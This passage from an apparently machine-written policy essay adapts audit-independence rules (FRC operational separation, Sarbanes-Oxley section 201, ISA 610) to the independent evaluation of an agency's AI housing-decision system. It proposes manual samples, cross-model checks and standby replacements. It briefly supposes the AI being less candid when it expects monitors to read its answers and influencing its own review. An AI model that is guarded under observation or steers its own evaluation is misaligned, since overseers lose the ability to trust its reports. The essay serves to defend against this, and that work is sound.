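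British audit firms offer a model. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all sell consulting as well as audits, and the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), wanted the auditors to be independent of the rest of the firm. In 2020 it asked the four to run their British audit practices separately within the same company, which it calls operational separation. According to CPIA (2026), a British centre for research on auditing, the principles include a separate profit and loss account and an audit board at each firm chaired by, and mostly made up of, independent non-executives. FRC's *Operational separation of audit practices* (2021) adds that auditors should earn nothing for passing business to colleagues, and that audit partners' profits should not persistently exceed what the audit practice contributes.

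The agency's evaluators would report to a board made up mostly of outsiders, and the evaluators' pay and promotion would not depend on how widely the agency used AI. Savings from the system should not pay for the evaluation team, because ending the system's authority would then end the team's funding.

The evaluators must also make the decision. If they only advise the agency head, who relies on the system every day, the dependence channel stays open where it does the most harm. The belief channel also stays open unless the evaluators work from the original records, as the panel of retired judges showed.

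The evidence from Britain is encouraging but limited. FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) reports that all four firms met the regulator's deadline and that audit quality had improved notably since 2020. It credits wider regulatory changes as well as the separation. All four firms made the change over the same period, so there is no similar, unchanged firm to compare them with.

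### Checks without any AI

Even a separate team may use another AI model with its own blind spots, so some checks should involve no AI. For these checks, staff draw decisions at random from the database, read the original applications and decide each one before they look at what the system did.

Reviewing 1,200 files at ten minutes each would take 200 of the three reviewers' roughly 700 hours. If 3 per cent of the system's decisions were wrong, the sample would estimate that figure to within about one percentage point. It would be much less reliable for individual districts and rare faults. With 20 districts, there would be only about 60 files from each, and a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 would have a 30 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

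Staff can get more from the same hours by using the sample to check another model's search. Suppose a model from a second developer reads all 200,000 decisions and flags 5,000 as doubtful. Staff then check 600 flagged files and 600 unflagged ones. They find 300 mistakes in the flagged files, which suggests about 2,500 among all 5,000. Staff need the unflagged files to estimate how many mistakes the model missed. They find only 6 there, but those 600 files represent 195,000 decisions, so the model probably missed about 1,950 mistakes. Because that estimate rests on only 6 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 700 to 4,200.

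People make mistakes too. Awuni and colleagues had two trained annotators compare the same 400 pairs of answers, and the annotators agreed on 266. Housing rules are more definite than judgements about which answer is better, but two reviewers should still decide some of the same files independently so that the agency knows how far to trust its own standard.

Manual checks improve the evidence, and they also help staff who each decide 400 files a year keep some of the skill they would lose by using the system constantly. The checks will also make the agency less afraid of managing without the system. They reveal mistakes that the agency would otherwise learn about only if the system reported them, though they don't show why the system made them.

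### The outside auditor

An outside auditor does not depend on the agency's system to write reports or on the agency for promotion. But whoever hires and pays the auditor can still influence it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields from finance to nursing homes and concluded that their value depends on details such as who selects the auditor, who pays, what records the auditor can demand and whether the findings become public.

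An independent auditor may also not know what to look for. Raji and colleagues point out that the American standards agency NIST tested commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers drew attention to the issue, NIST found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

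Financial auditing has had to make detailed rules about conflicts. Section 201 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* makes it unlawful for an accounting firm to audit a listed company and sell it certain services at the same time. The Act names eight kinds of service:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management functions and human resources
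- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit

A ninth item lets the regulator add to the list. Other services, including tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years.

Several of these services would leave an auditor checking its own work. A firm that keeps a company's books is unlikely to be the best judge of whether they are right. This would be a problem even if the firm provided the services for free. Research on auditors' fees gives only mixed support for the separate concern that selling such services makes auditors more lenient.

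For AI oversight the rule has to be reversed, because here the system being evaluated helps its evaluators. A version for the agency would forbid the housing system from compiling the performance file, writing the test software, choosing the sample, grading the results or drafting the recommendation. Evaluators would need advance approval from someone outside the office to use the system for anything else. They would also rotate so that nobody spent a whole career working with one system.

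A law that copied section 201 would not stop an auditor of an AI developer from having the developer's model write the audit report. The section covers services that an auditor sells to its client, but not products that the auditor buys from the client. Rules that make evaluators disclose their financial interests leave the same gap. An AI audit law would need an explicit rule on whether auditors may use the model they are auditing, and for what.

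The FRC, which regulates auditors, says it has published guidance for audit firms on using generative and agentic AI tools (FRC, 2026). In an ordinary financial audit, though, the auditor is not judging the tool.

### How much help the judged party may give

The rule closest to the agency's situation is in an international auditing standard, the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors*. Large companies often employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its management or board. An outside auditor may want their help in carrying out its own audit. The standard calls this direct assistance and allows it under strict conditions.

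The outside auditor must first ask the internal auditors about anything that could threaten their objectivity, and must not use anyone who faces a significant threat or lacks the necessary skill. Four kinds of work are always off limits to them:

- significant judgements in the audit
- higher-risk matters that call for more than limited judgement
- work they have already been involved in and have reported on, or will report on, within the company
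- decisions about how far the outside auditor should rely on them

When an outside auditor borrows staff from the company being audited, the company must promise in writing not to interfere. The auditor then supervises the borrowed staff, takes their lack of independence into account when reviewing their work, and rechecks some of the underlying evidence. The auditor must tell the company's board or audit committee in advance how much help it plans to use, and it remains solely responsible for the opinion.

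Some national authorities thought even this too permissive. To protect auditors' independence, Australia's auditing standards board banned direct assistance (AUASB, 2013). South Africa's regulator also decided on a ban at first, but reconsidered within three months after consulting on how much auditors used direct assistance (IRBA, *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, 2014).

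The housing system would probably fail the standard's first test. An internal auditor works for the company but usually did not make the transactions under review, whereas the system decided every application itself. A fresh copy of the system would do no better, because it would be reviewing decisions that came from the same training as its own.

On a generous reading, the standard would let the system do work that needs little judgement, such as sorting files by district or converting them to a common format, while staff repeated part of it by hand. The system's explanation of the refusals in March could not count as a finding. The supplier would have to give the written promise, which should include not altering the model during the review. The agency would also have to tell the ministry beforehand how it planned to use the system. Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6 was candid, but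 it came with the results. A rule like this one would have let somebody outside the evaluation object before the debugging began.

### Can a separate evaluator know enough?

The more an agency separates its evaluators from the system, the less they may understand it. Programme staff who use the system every day notice when its answers become vaguer or when it starts to treat one kind of tenancy oddly. Evaluators who come once a year to check a sample against a pass mark may miss both changes. The British reformers took this problem seriously: one argument for separating audit practices within firms, instead of splitting the firms up, was that auditors would keep ready access to colleagues who understood tax or strategy (CPIA, 2026).

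One reply is for the agency to compel disclosure from the supplier, since nobody can be sure of compelling a model to reveal its reasons. The agency's contract can require the supplier to hand over version histories, test results and known faults, with termination as the penalty for leaving something out. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed had some way to get confidential information, while outside evaluators of AI products have struggled to get access. An auditor with a legal right to records also doesn't have to bargain for them. METR, which depended on Anthropic's consent, had to accept a possible veto over publication.

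Information can also flow in one direction, from the programme staff to the evaluators. The staff would hand over the raw records, complaints and their own exchanges with the system. The evaluators would reveal nothing about their tests or provisional findings until they had decided. This would let the evaluators learn from the staff's experience without giving the system a chance to adapt to the review.

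One weakness is that if advisers repeat everything to the monitors, a system that responds to consequences, like the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model, would be as guarded with the advisers as with the monitors. The agency can check for this by repeating the earlier test on forty copies and varying who the copies think will read their answers. It can also give more weight to records that exist whether or not the system is candid.

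Logs are the most important of these records, because the evaluators can examine them without asking the system anything. Three people can't read them all, but they could use another developer's model to search them and then check a sample of its work themselves.

The objection is therefore strongest where logs are poor and the supplier can refuse to answer. Separation reduces candour little if the system never needed the staff's advice. The agency would still lose the practical knowledge of people who work with the system every day, but it can keep much of that knowledge by interviewing them.

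### The agency's next review

No single arrangement closes all three channels, but the agency can combine several within its existing six weeks. In January it sends the ministry its tests and pass marks and arranges for another supplier's assistant to be ready to take over the office work. When the review begins, someone outside the programme draws the sample directly from the database. The three reviewers spend about 200 hours deciding 1,200 files and another 50 on second readings of 300 of them, which leaves about 450 hours for interviews, logs and the report.

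The second supplier's model searches the remaining decisions, and half of the manual sample comes from those it did not flag. The reviewers question the housing system only after they have recorded their findings. They do this in writing, in new sessions, and check its answers against the logs. They write the report themselves, and a ministry official who does not use the system then makes the decision. An outside auditor repeats part of the work every third year, or after any failed test, under a contract that bars it from using the housing model.

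If the agency could make only two of these changes, the manual sample and the standby assistant would probably help most. The sample gives the agency facts that no model has filtered, and the standby assistant makes it easier to act on them.

| Arrangement | Disclosure channel | Dependence channel | Belief channel | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the same model | Open | Open | Removes leniency towards work the grader has just produced | Almost none | Experiments by Khullar and colleagues |
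| Another model from the same developer | Open | Weaker if the sibling can do the office work | Catches some errors, with slight favouritism | A second model to run | Awuni and colleagues; *Chain-of-Models* |
| Another developer's model | Open | Much weaker if it can replace the adviser | Catches more, but leading models share many errors | A second contract and false alarms | Hossain and colleagues; Kim and colleagues; Goel and colleagues |
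| Tests and pass marks fixed first | Limits bargaining | Limits excuses for renewal | Stops the system choosing the measures | Unforeseen faults | Mostly reasoning, with examples from research practice |
| Team barred from using the system | Closed, but the team may learn less | Closed if the team decides | Closed only if the team starts from raw records | Extra staff and lost familiarity | British audit reform, without a comparison group |
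| Share of checks without AI | Weaker, since files reveal mistakes but not reasons | Weaker, since staff keep their skills | Closed for what the sample covers | Staff time; rare faults escape | Sampling theory |
| Outside auditor | Closed only with a right to records | Closed if the auditor needs neither the model nor repeat business | Depends on the auditor's records and tools | Fees, delay and confidentiality disputes | Mixed research on auditors; METR's review |
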